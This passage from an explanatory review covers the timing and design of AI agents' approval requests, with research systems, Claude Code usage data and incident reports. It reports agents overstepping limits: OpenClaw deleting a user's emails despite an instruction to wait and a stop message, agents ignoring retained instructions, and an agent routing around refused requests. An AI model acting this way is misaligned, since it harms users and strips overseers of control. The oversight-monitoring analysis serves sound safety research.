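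At the end of the paper's example, two steps remain, each with an 85% chance of success. Checking a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Confirming a step takes 1.53 units on average, because 15% of the time the user has to inspect it, have it redone and check again. Checking after each of the two steps therefore takes 3.06 units.

With one check at the end, there is a 15% chance that the earlier step went wrong. That error adds one inspection and two redone steps, and puts the user back where they started. There is a 12.75% chance that only the later step went wrong, which adds two inspections and one redone step and leaves one step to confirm. The expected total is 2.39 units, so the model skips the middle check. If redoing a step took five units, the middle check would be barely worthwhile, reducing the total from 4.50 units to 4.47.

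In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's intermediate checks, they finished in 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the intermediate checks. These checks cut the time by about 29% on tasks with an early error but added 4.5% on tasks with a late one. People also spent 38% less time on each check, since each covered fewer steps. The results don't show whether participants missed fewer errors.

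Most of the gain probably comes from checking the right number of times. In simulations, schedules with the best average number of checks, but with the checks placed at random, were only slightly slower than the model's schedules.

The participants had no other work, so the times don't include time lost to interruptions. The model saved 36 seconds a task. A single extra check that pulled a developer away from a report would cancel that saving if the developer took more than 36 seconds to get back into it. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people took 10 to 15 minutes.

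The model also fits approvals poorly because it checks work that the agent has already done. It assumes that redoing a step undoes the damage, but a check after the migration would come too late for the dropped column. It also assumes that people recognise every error they look at, although in 5 of the preliminary study's 40 trials they failed to identify an error. Because the model considers only time, more reliable agents get fewer checks. In a simulated task of 16 steps, it placed a check after nearly every step when each had a 70% chance of success, but only one at the end when each had a 99% chance. A single check is sensible for a shopping cart, but for a production database, the 1% chance of failure at each step may justify several. The researchers suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future work.

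### Budgets for questions

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limited how often an agent could ask instead of choosing when. Their interruption budget is a cap on the number of messages with optional questions that an agent can send during one task. They also measured how much the questions demand of the user:

attention cost = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)], summed over all questions

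A language model gives each question a readability score r from 0 to 20 and a value score v from 0 to 10. The value score is high only if the task needs the answer, the conversation doesn't already contain it, the agent can't look it up and the user can supply it. A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 takes 1.4 units. An equally readable question that the agent could have answered itself might have a value of 1 and take 2.1 units.

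The formula accounts for some differences in fatigue that the number of questions doesn't explain. Two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75% of the cases where they had a preference, they found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring. Pointless questions caused the fatigue, while the length of the questions predicted the annotators' choices little better than chance.

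Zhang and colleagues tested question budgets with eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of task reward | Share kept of the reward that asking adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

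Agents with question budgets kept 86 to 94% of the total reward they earned with unlimited questions. These percentages overstate how well the budgets worked, because agents that never asked questions scored about 35 points. Unlimited questions added about 14 points, and a budget of one question lost half of that gain. Still, a firm limit worked better than an instruction to ask sparingly, which reduced attention cost by only 16%.

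A budget doesn't determine which questions the agent asks, so the researchers added a review step. The same language model compares each proposed question with a record of the user's earlier answers and can approve, replace or block it. At the same budget, this reduced attention cost by another 13% with little loss of reward. The review removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. On the shopping tasks, however, the model sometimes treated options listed on a product page as things the user had asked for, and so blocked questions the agent needed to ask.

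These results are about clarification questions. Confirmations that a service's own rules require don't count towards the budget, and only 5% of the questions agents asked when they had no limit were optional confirmations. A language model played the users, who were never busy or tired.

The exemption for required confirmations matters because, once the budget runs out, the system blocks further questions and tells the agent to continue with reasonable defaults and its best judgement. This works like a timeout that defaults to going ahead, except that nobody sees the question first. It may be acceptable for a shopper's preferred size, but an agent that had used up its budget on questions about column names shouldn't be free to run the migration without asking.

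The budget also applies to each task separately, so ten agents with three questions each could still send one person 30 questions. The shared-attention model of Wang, Liu and Wang addresses this problem by making agents compete for the same person's time.

### Asking quietly and asking during the run

*Calm Agent* describes a desktop prototype, Orvlet, that runs small background tasks such as playing music or tracking share prices. Each task appears at the edge of the screen as a small label, which fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. When the agent needs information, its question also appears at the edge, without taking over the keyboard, and stays until the user reads or dismisses it.

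This design prevents a user who is typing a report from answering a prompt by accident, which can happen with pop-ups. Users probably take longer to notice requests, though, and the researchers demonstrate the design with scenarios instead of a user study. A quiet display is safe for approvals only if the agent waits until the user notices the request.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied waits of a minute or two. They interviewed 12 daily users of agents, who often couldn't tell how long a run would take. Participants felt they were wasting time if they watched the agent, and lost their focus on the task if they switched to something else.

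The researchers built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. While the agent works, another model reads its reasoning, code and output. This second model suggests ideas to explore and lists decisions the agent made without instructions, such as a formula for how many dishes a shared dinner needs. The user can open an item, ask about it, or draft an instruction for the agent's next turn.

An early version showed cards that appeared during waits and then vanished, but these drew too much attention, so the final version changes a few lines of text in a permanent panel. It offers more items the longer a wait lasts and adds none while the user is typing to the agent. Pu and colleagues also tried to predict how long each wait would last, but the predictions weren't accurate enough to use. Scheduling approvals has a similar problem, because reserving ten minutes in a developer's calendar for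 a migration review requires a fair idea of when the agent will reach the migration.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried Sidecar while making videos or web prototypes. A typical wait for the agent was about 75 seconds. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without Sidecar. They opened 45 of its 112 items, dismissed five and left the other 62 alone. Six people discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, early enough to stop the agent or prepare a correction. But participants' median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

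Following the agent's decisions as it makes them could shorten a reviewer's noticing and reorientation time. Sidecar achieves this partly by keeping people from doing anything else, which suits a 75-second wait better than half an hour of work on a report. Sidecar also leaves the agent running, so if the migration were one of the listed decisions, it could finish before the developer opened the item. People left more than half of the items unopened.

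### Choosing which actions need a person

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to classify each proposed action as execute, ask or refuse. Claude Code's classifier, which blocked 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, only allows or blocks actions.

Safety Sentry gives each class a probability. If "refuse" has the highest, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

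q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

and lets the action run if q is at least a threshold τ, or asks the user if q is lower. Suppose the probabilities are 60% for execute, 30% for ask and 10% for refuse, so that q is 0.67. With the threshold of 0.68 that the researchers use for their main results, the agent has to ask. With a threshold of 0.5, it goes ahead. In their tests, the threshold with the best balance of errors was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a system that handles support tickets.

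A developer could also derive the threshold from costs. If skipping a needed question costs U on average and asking a needless one costs O, τ should be U/(U + O), provided the probabilities are accurate. With U at ten dollars and O at 50 cents, τ is 0.95. A threshold of 0.68 would be right only if skipping a needed question cost about twice as much as asking a needless one, and that ratio seems far too low for a production database.

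Safety Sentry chose the correct class for 91% of 1,436 test actions, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose model tested. It asked about 5% of the actions it should have let run, and ran 5% of those it should have asked about. Its accuracy was 85% on an email service it hadn't seen in training. Two language models labelled the actions, and Chen and colleagues resolved the models' disagreements and audited the test set. No users answered the questions, so the figures measure how well the system's decisions to ask match the labels, not whether asking prevents harm.

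The labels also depend on the user. Some records include a note on the user's preferences, for example that they want to confirm anything irreversible or have already approved a routine task. In a test where adding such a note changed the correct label, Safety Sentry was right 87% of the time. When the notes were contradictory or out of date, its accuracy on a set of 100 cases fell from 87% to 81%, and it failed to ask in 12% of the cases where it should have.

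The "ask" class combines requests that need different handling. A missing payment amount calls for a clarification question, and an irreversible action calls for approval. An agent that hasn't checked whether a support ticket is resolved may be able to look it up without asking. A scheduler would need to separate these cases, because a user can supply an amount between two emails but needs more time to review a migration.

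The agent also cannot choose to ask later. If a developer lowered the threshold during busy periods to reduce interruptions, the agent would run more actions without approval, but it should instead hold them until the reviewer is free.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from each developer when to ask for approval. It uses 13 features to score each proposed action, including the size of the change, how much other code it affects, whether it involves security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The system adjusts the features' weights after each of the developer's decisions. In the paper's example, actions that score above 0.9 run silently, those between 0.2 and 0.9 run but appear in a summary for later review, and those below 0.2 wait for an answer. Fixed rules, such as never editing production settings, override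 the score.

The middle band is very permissive because it lets an action with a score of 0.25 go ahead. The system learns its score from past approvals and refusals, so 0.25 means that the developer would approve roughly one such action in four. Later inspection is enough for a reversible code edit, but the migration would need a fixed rule.

Another weakness is that the agent's own stated confidence is one of the features. For all three simulated developers in the paper, training made high confidence count more towards automatic approval, so an agent that is confidently wrong could reduce the oversight it receives.

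In the test, each simulated developer had supplied 20 past decisions before Hedwig completed two small programming tasks with 11 edits in all. A separate language model judged that a cautious developer would want to see four of the edits. Hedwig asked about those four and two more. For a permissive developer, who would want to see none, it asked about four. This single run without real users shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how well. Hedwig learns mainly from approvals, which can reflect inattention as much as trust. It partly guards against this by recording signs of how carefully the developer reviews changes.

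### Information about the action, the reviewer and the answer

The table shows what information each system uses.

| System | About the action | About the reviewer's attention | About the quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check scheduler | Each step's chance of success and the time to redo it | Average time to check a result | None; assumes people spot every error |
| Question budget with review | Whether the agent already has the answer or can look it up | Number of questions left | None |
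| Orvlet | The task's goal, state and controls | Whether the user is interacting with the task | None |
| Sidecar | The agent's reasoning, code and output | Length of the wait; whether the user is typing to the agent | None |
| Safety Sentry | The proposed action, earlier steps and the user's task | None, only notes on the user's preferences | None |
| Hedwig | Thirteen features, such as size and security | None about the present moment | Signs of careful review, but not whether the answer was right |

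The systems have detailed information about the action but almost none about the reviewer's other work. None uses a calendar or detects that the developer is in the middle of a paragraph. Shukla and colleagues suggest adding the scheduler from *When Should Users Check?* to Hedwig as a timing layer. That would time requests by the agent's progress through its task, regardless of whether the developer is free. The suggestion does fit the preference of 11 of the 21 engineers in Hedwig's survey, who wanted to hear from an agent at milestones.

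### Batching

A system can also reduce interruptions by holding requests and delivering several together. The main drawback, as *Calm Agent* notes, is that grouping can delay an urgent decision.

Suppose that λ requests arrive an hour and the system delivers them n at a time. If each interruption costs c and each waiting request costs k an hour, the total cost per hour is

λc/n + k(n − 1)/2

The first term is the penalty for interruptions, which falls as batches grow. The second is the penalty for delay, which depends on the average number of requests waiting, (n − 1)/2.

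With four requests an hour and ten dollars of lost work per interruption, sending each request immediately costs 40 dollars an hour. If the agents have other work and each waiting request costs only five dollars an hour, batches of four reduce the total to 17.50 dollars an hour, while batches of eight cost 22.50. If the agents sit idle at the earlier price of 72 dollars an hour, even batches of two cost 56 dollars, more than interrupting each time. The savings from batching therefore depend on agents being able to ask early and keep working.

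Longer waits also make requests more likely to go out of date. In batches of four, the first request waits 45 minutes on average for the others to arrive. If the facts behind each request change once every four hours, about one in six of these first requests will be out of date before the reviewer sees it.

Batching reduces interruptions but not reading time. Four migrations that take six minutes each still need 24 minutes, and a reviewer with only ten minutes free may rush through them. In the example, batches of four save 5.63 dollars per request. If one request in a hundred would do 10,000 dollars of damage, a drop of six percentage points in the catch rate would wipe out that saving. Nobody has measured whether batching lowers the catch rate for approvals. Speier, Valacich and Vessey found that students answered simple questions about equally well in a batch and one at a time, but migrations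 are harder to review.

Asking for a single answer to several proposals is riskier. If each of four actions has a 1% chance of being harmful, the bundle has a 3.9% chance of containing at least one harmful action, and a reviewer can stop that action only by refusing the other three as well.

Bundling does less damage to clarification questions, because the user can answer each part. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the budget limited the number of messages, not questions, and each message contained about two questions. Agents limited to one message still obtained 1.7 pieces of information per session, compared with 2.1 without a limit. A batch of approval requests should let the user answer separately for each action, without a button that approves them all.

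If recalling a project takes a developer three minutes, batching four requests about the same migration can save nine minutes without shortening the check, because the developer recalls the project once instead of four times. Batching four requests from agents on different projects saves none of this time. When an urgent request has to interrupt the developer anyway, related requests can follow it immediately with little extra disruption, as long as the agents that sent them will wait if the developer reads only the first.

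## Records and accounts from agents in use

Records from ordinary work cover months of requests about people's own files and databases, which the experiments couldn't reproduce. But nobody assigned the conditions at random, and logs rarely show which approved actions were harmful.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. This is plausible, because a plan usually arrives soon after the developer has described the task, so the developer has little to recall. A permission prompt often arrives while the developer is doing other work, and looks much like earlier prompts.

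But plans may also be wrong more often. A developer can send one back because it uses the wrong library or leaves out a feature, even if it isn't dangerous. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't built anything yet. And each plan contains many decisions. If developers objected to 3% of the decisions in a plan, the same rate at which they reject ordinary prompts, they would reject about 39% of plans with 16 decisions without giving any single decision more thought.

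The two rates can't show which reading is right. Researchers could test this by planting the same flaw, such as a dropped column, in a plan for some developers and in a command prompt for others. If developers caught it more often in the plan, that would support moving more approvals to the start of a task, at least for actions the agent can foresee.

The 97% also covers only the prompts people see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command. By June 2026, half of the active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover Python or Node, which can run almost any code.

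A badly timed prompt could therefore do more harm than one hurried answer. If it annoys a developer enough to turn off later prompts, the developer loses the chance to refuse any later request. The formulas for the cost of interruption have no term for this risk. Anthropic's figures don't show how often developers turn off prompts because of bad timing rather than because there are too many.

### Harm in flagged sessions

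Anthropic also compared serious harm under manual approval and under its classifier. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 was equivalent to deleting rows from a production database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% included harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier.

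The direction of the gap agrees with the tester experiment, in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people refused. Its size is much less certain, because it depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there are 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 classifier sessions, and six in each group contain serious harm. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 classifier sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both methods are equally safe. This could happen if a blocked action also triggers a flag. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag or how many sessions the model graded.

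The classifier was optional at the time, so people also chose which kind of review to use. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts on Anthropic's website, describes how Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, turns the classifier off for work on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many developers do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that can cause severe harm, and the manual figure would be higher even if people reviewed as well as the classifier.

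One bias may be in the opposite direction, because sessions with the classifier probably last longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm in each one.

The change of default in August allows a better comparison. Anthropic could measure serious harm across all sessions, flagged or not, before and after the change, and compare the trend with that among business customers whose default changed later.

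### Automated review as the default

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode, which uses the classifier, unless the user has chosen another default. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. The change is consistent with Anthropic's earlier argument that requiring approval for every action creates friction without necessarily improving safety (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*).

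Some decisions still reach a person.

| Decision | How it reaches a person |
|---|---|
| An action the classifier has blocked | If the agent finds no safer route, it may ask the user for permission |
| Later actions in a session with many blocks | Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in total |
| Missing information | Agents at the company Garner Health pause when they can't find the context they need |
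| Messages to other people | A manager at Garner Health excluded these from automatic approval |
| Changes to production infrastructure | Anthropic recommends manual review, and users like Kunsman switch to it |
| Finished code | Engineers at Adobe and Nuro review it after the agent's run |

A few actions don't reach a prompt. For example, the classifier never approves sending secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

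Vorwerck reports that the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This may save less attention than it seems to. If an interruption used to take 20 seconds and now takes three minutes because the developer has lost track of the work, the total time spent on interruptions is the same.

A larger share of the remaining requests should also be harmful, which gives people more reason to read them. Yan's participants didn't become more careful when they saw fewer prompts, but they had only a few minutes of practice. Careful reading matters most when the agent asks permission for something the classifier has blocked, because a person who approves by reflex can overrule a classifier that reviews requests better than they do. Anthropic's announcement gives no approval rate for these requests.

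Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started building a prototype in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to Slack for a person to review. He dropped it when auto mode came out, and has since let an agent run from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If the agent had needed an answer from him at 10:15, it would have had to find other work or sit idle until he woke up.

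### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

Agents often sit idle even in the daytime, at least at one company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's own staff and concluded that human attention limits what the agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the elapsed time in sessions was spent waiting for a person's input. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

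Better timing of approvals would recover only part of that 80%. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news service Tencent Tech (腾讯科技), the waiting includes time when the agent needs instructions, confirmation of a result or a next step. Since Anthropic's staff use Claude Code in auto mode by default, permission prompts probably account for little of the waiting. Much of the time, the agent may have finished its task.

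The figure also depends heavily on how the researchers counted nights and abandoned sessions. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes, waits ten minutes in total for short replies, and then asks a question at six in the evening that the developer answers at nine the next morning. It has been idle for 97% of the session. Leaving out waits of more than half an hour lowers the share to 25%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) describes the same half-hour cut-off for the six-to-one figure, which also assumes a 40-hour week for employees, but doesn't mention a cut-off for the 80%.

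A ratio of six to one means 240 agent hours a week for each employee. If those were all hours of active work and made up only 20% of elapsed time, each employee would have about seven sessions open day and night. If the 240 hours already include short waits and 80% of them were idle, the agents would do only 48 hours of work a week per employee. The amount of active work differs fivefold between these two readings, so neither the ratio nor the idle share should serve as an estimate of the work lost to slow approvals.

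It's also unclear how much idle time costs. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. When an agent waits overnight with a finished draft, the delay may cost almost nothing, but a delay that holds up a repair could be expensive.

The amount agents write shows the shortage of attention more clearly. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department: 12 hours for marketing and communications, 26 for legal and policy staff, 43 for finance and 424 for engineering and research. Nobody needs to read every line of an agent's output, but a week has only 168 hours, so engineers have to choose what to skip.

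Some staff have built tools to help them choose among requests. One engineer set up an agent to triage other agents' requests. This is part of a broader shift towards what the researchers call meta-work, such as writing instructions for groups of agents and monitoring them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions.

Triage is needed partly because the agents communicate urgency badly. An engineer in the study compared them to children who sound as alarmed about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger. Hochstein says the agents do this because they have no good model of the engineer's goals and current state, so they can't judge when to ask for attention. A triage agent could make up for the poor urgency signals by ranking requests, but to time them well it would also need to know whether the engineer is free. The published accounts of the triage agent don't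 describe any test of whether it puts the right requests first.

Even a scheduler that could detect breakpoints might find few good ones in this workplace. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and according to the study, a break from managing agents is usually a meeting.

### When developers stop reading

Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed developers about how they handle requests. The 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions could choose more than one answer.

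| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

These are self-reports, so they probably understate how often people click without reading. The volunteers may also care more about permissions than most developers do. Still, fewer than half said they read requests carefully, and the rest had no reason to admit that they didn't.

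Familiarity was the main reason people gave for reading less. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Others cited the number of requests or relied on the sandbox to contain any damage. An interviewee with a three-hour deadline described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it.

A scheduler can do little when a developer is close to a deadline and doesn't intend to read approval requests. It can hold a request until the developer finishes a function, but the developer will still be under deadline pressure. A model that measures only whether someone is typing or talking would still classify several moments that afternoon as good times to ask.

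The survey also suggests that people stay more attentive to some requests than others. Most respondents reported taking extra care with deletions and surprises, so a developer might click through 50 routine commands and still stop at one marked as deleting a table. The migration prompt wouldn't trigger this care, because it didn't show that a column would be dropped.

### Reports of damaged files

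Public complaints show what happens when an agent makes a mistake and its user has these habits. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly on software projects' issue trackers. The reports covered 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

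The burden of reviewing contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Six reports involved both problems.

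Better timing would have helped in few of these cases. When users had turned prompts off, there was nothing to schedule, although better-timed prompts might have persuaded some users to leave them on. When the prompt was uninformative, even a reviewer with a free hour would have had to open the script to find the problem.

The categories don't include people who misread a clear prompt because they were busy. Such mistakes may still be common, since someone who approved a deletion without looking may not mention it in a public complaint. The collection also leaves out every harmful action that a reviewer refused, so it can't show how often approval works.

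Zhong and colleagues propose putting off most reviews. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer and applies them to the real files only when the user accepts them. The agent can keep working, and the user can review the changes hours later. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary layer for the user to reject.

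This removes most of the harm from delay, so the reviewer can wait for a long break instead of answering between two paragraphs. It works only for changes the software can hold back. A program can't take back a password it has already sent, so YoloFS asks before an agent opens sensitive files. YoloFS also wouldn't hold back the migration if the database ran on another machine.

An agent can act without asking for approval, even when told to wait for it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who led alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that she had asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, and told it not to act until she approved. The agent started deleting emails anyway. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was working on to stop it.

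Yue said that her inbox was too large for the agent's working memory, so the software condensed the conversation and lost her instruction to wait. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an instruction disappeared this way, and 38 in which the agent still had the instruction but ignored it.

No model of Yue's attention would have prevented this, because the agent never sent her an approval request. She quickly noticed the problem and decided what to do, but her decision had no effect until she reached the computer. A pause that the software enforces before each deletion doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. People who leave agents running also need a way to stop them remotely that works even if the agent doesn't read its messages.

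### Signs of considered approval in a log

To tell whether reviewers are reading what they approve, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends planting errors and looking at how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether the prompt names the specific resource affected. If the log shows that reviewers approve reflexively, the framework moves the agent to a more autonomous tier.

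Response latency is the easiest of these to measure, but the timer needs to start when the reviewer opens the request, or time spent away from the desk before then will count as reading time. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word migration file takes two minutes to read, so someone who approves it after five seconds hasn't read it. A longer time doesn't prove that anyone read it, so the log should also record whether the reviewer opened the file.

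Edits are stronger evidence, because a reviewer who changes a proposal must have understood at least part of it. They work well for plans and draft emails but less well for commands, where many prompts offer little more than yes and no. A written reason for refusing can also show that the reviewer understood the proposal.

The refusal rate alone can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and each refuses 30. One refuses at random and will probably catch none of the harmful requests. The other catches eight and also refuses 22 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, the same rate as Claude Code's users. To tell the two reviewers apart, the company would have to check afterwards which requests in a sample of approved and refused ones were harmful.

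It would also have to check what happened after each refusal. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route stayed within the limits behind the refusals. A log would show that the reviewer stopped the agent several times, even if the agent later did what the developer had been trying to prevent.

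Planted errors can also show whether the simpler measures are worth using. A company could compare reading times, opened files and edits for the planted errors that reviewers caught and those they missed. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors when they opened the file and 10% when they didn't, the company could monitor how often people open files in ordinary work, where it doesn't know which requests are harmful.

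Reviewers who know about these measures can change their behaviour to look more careful. If approvals in under ten seconds count as careless, a reviewer can wait eleven seconds, or open a file without reading it. The company also has an incentive to make the log look better if it would otherwise have to classify its agent as more autonomous. It would need to keep planting new errors to check whether reviewers with longer reading times still caught more of them.
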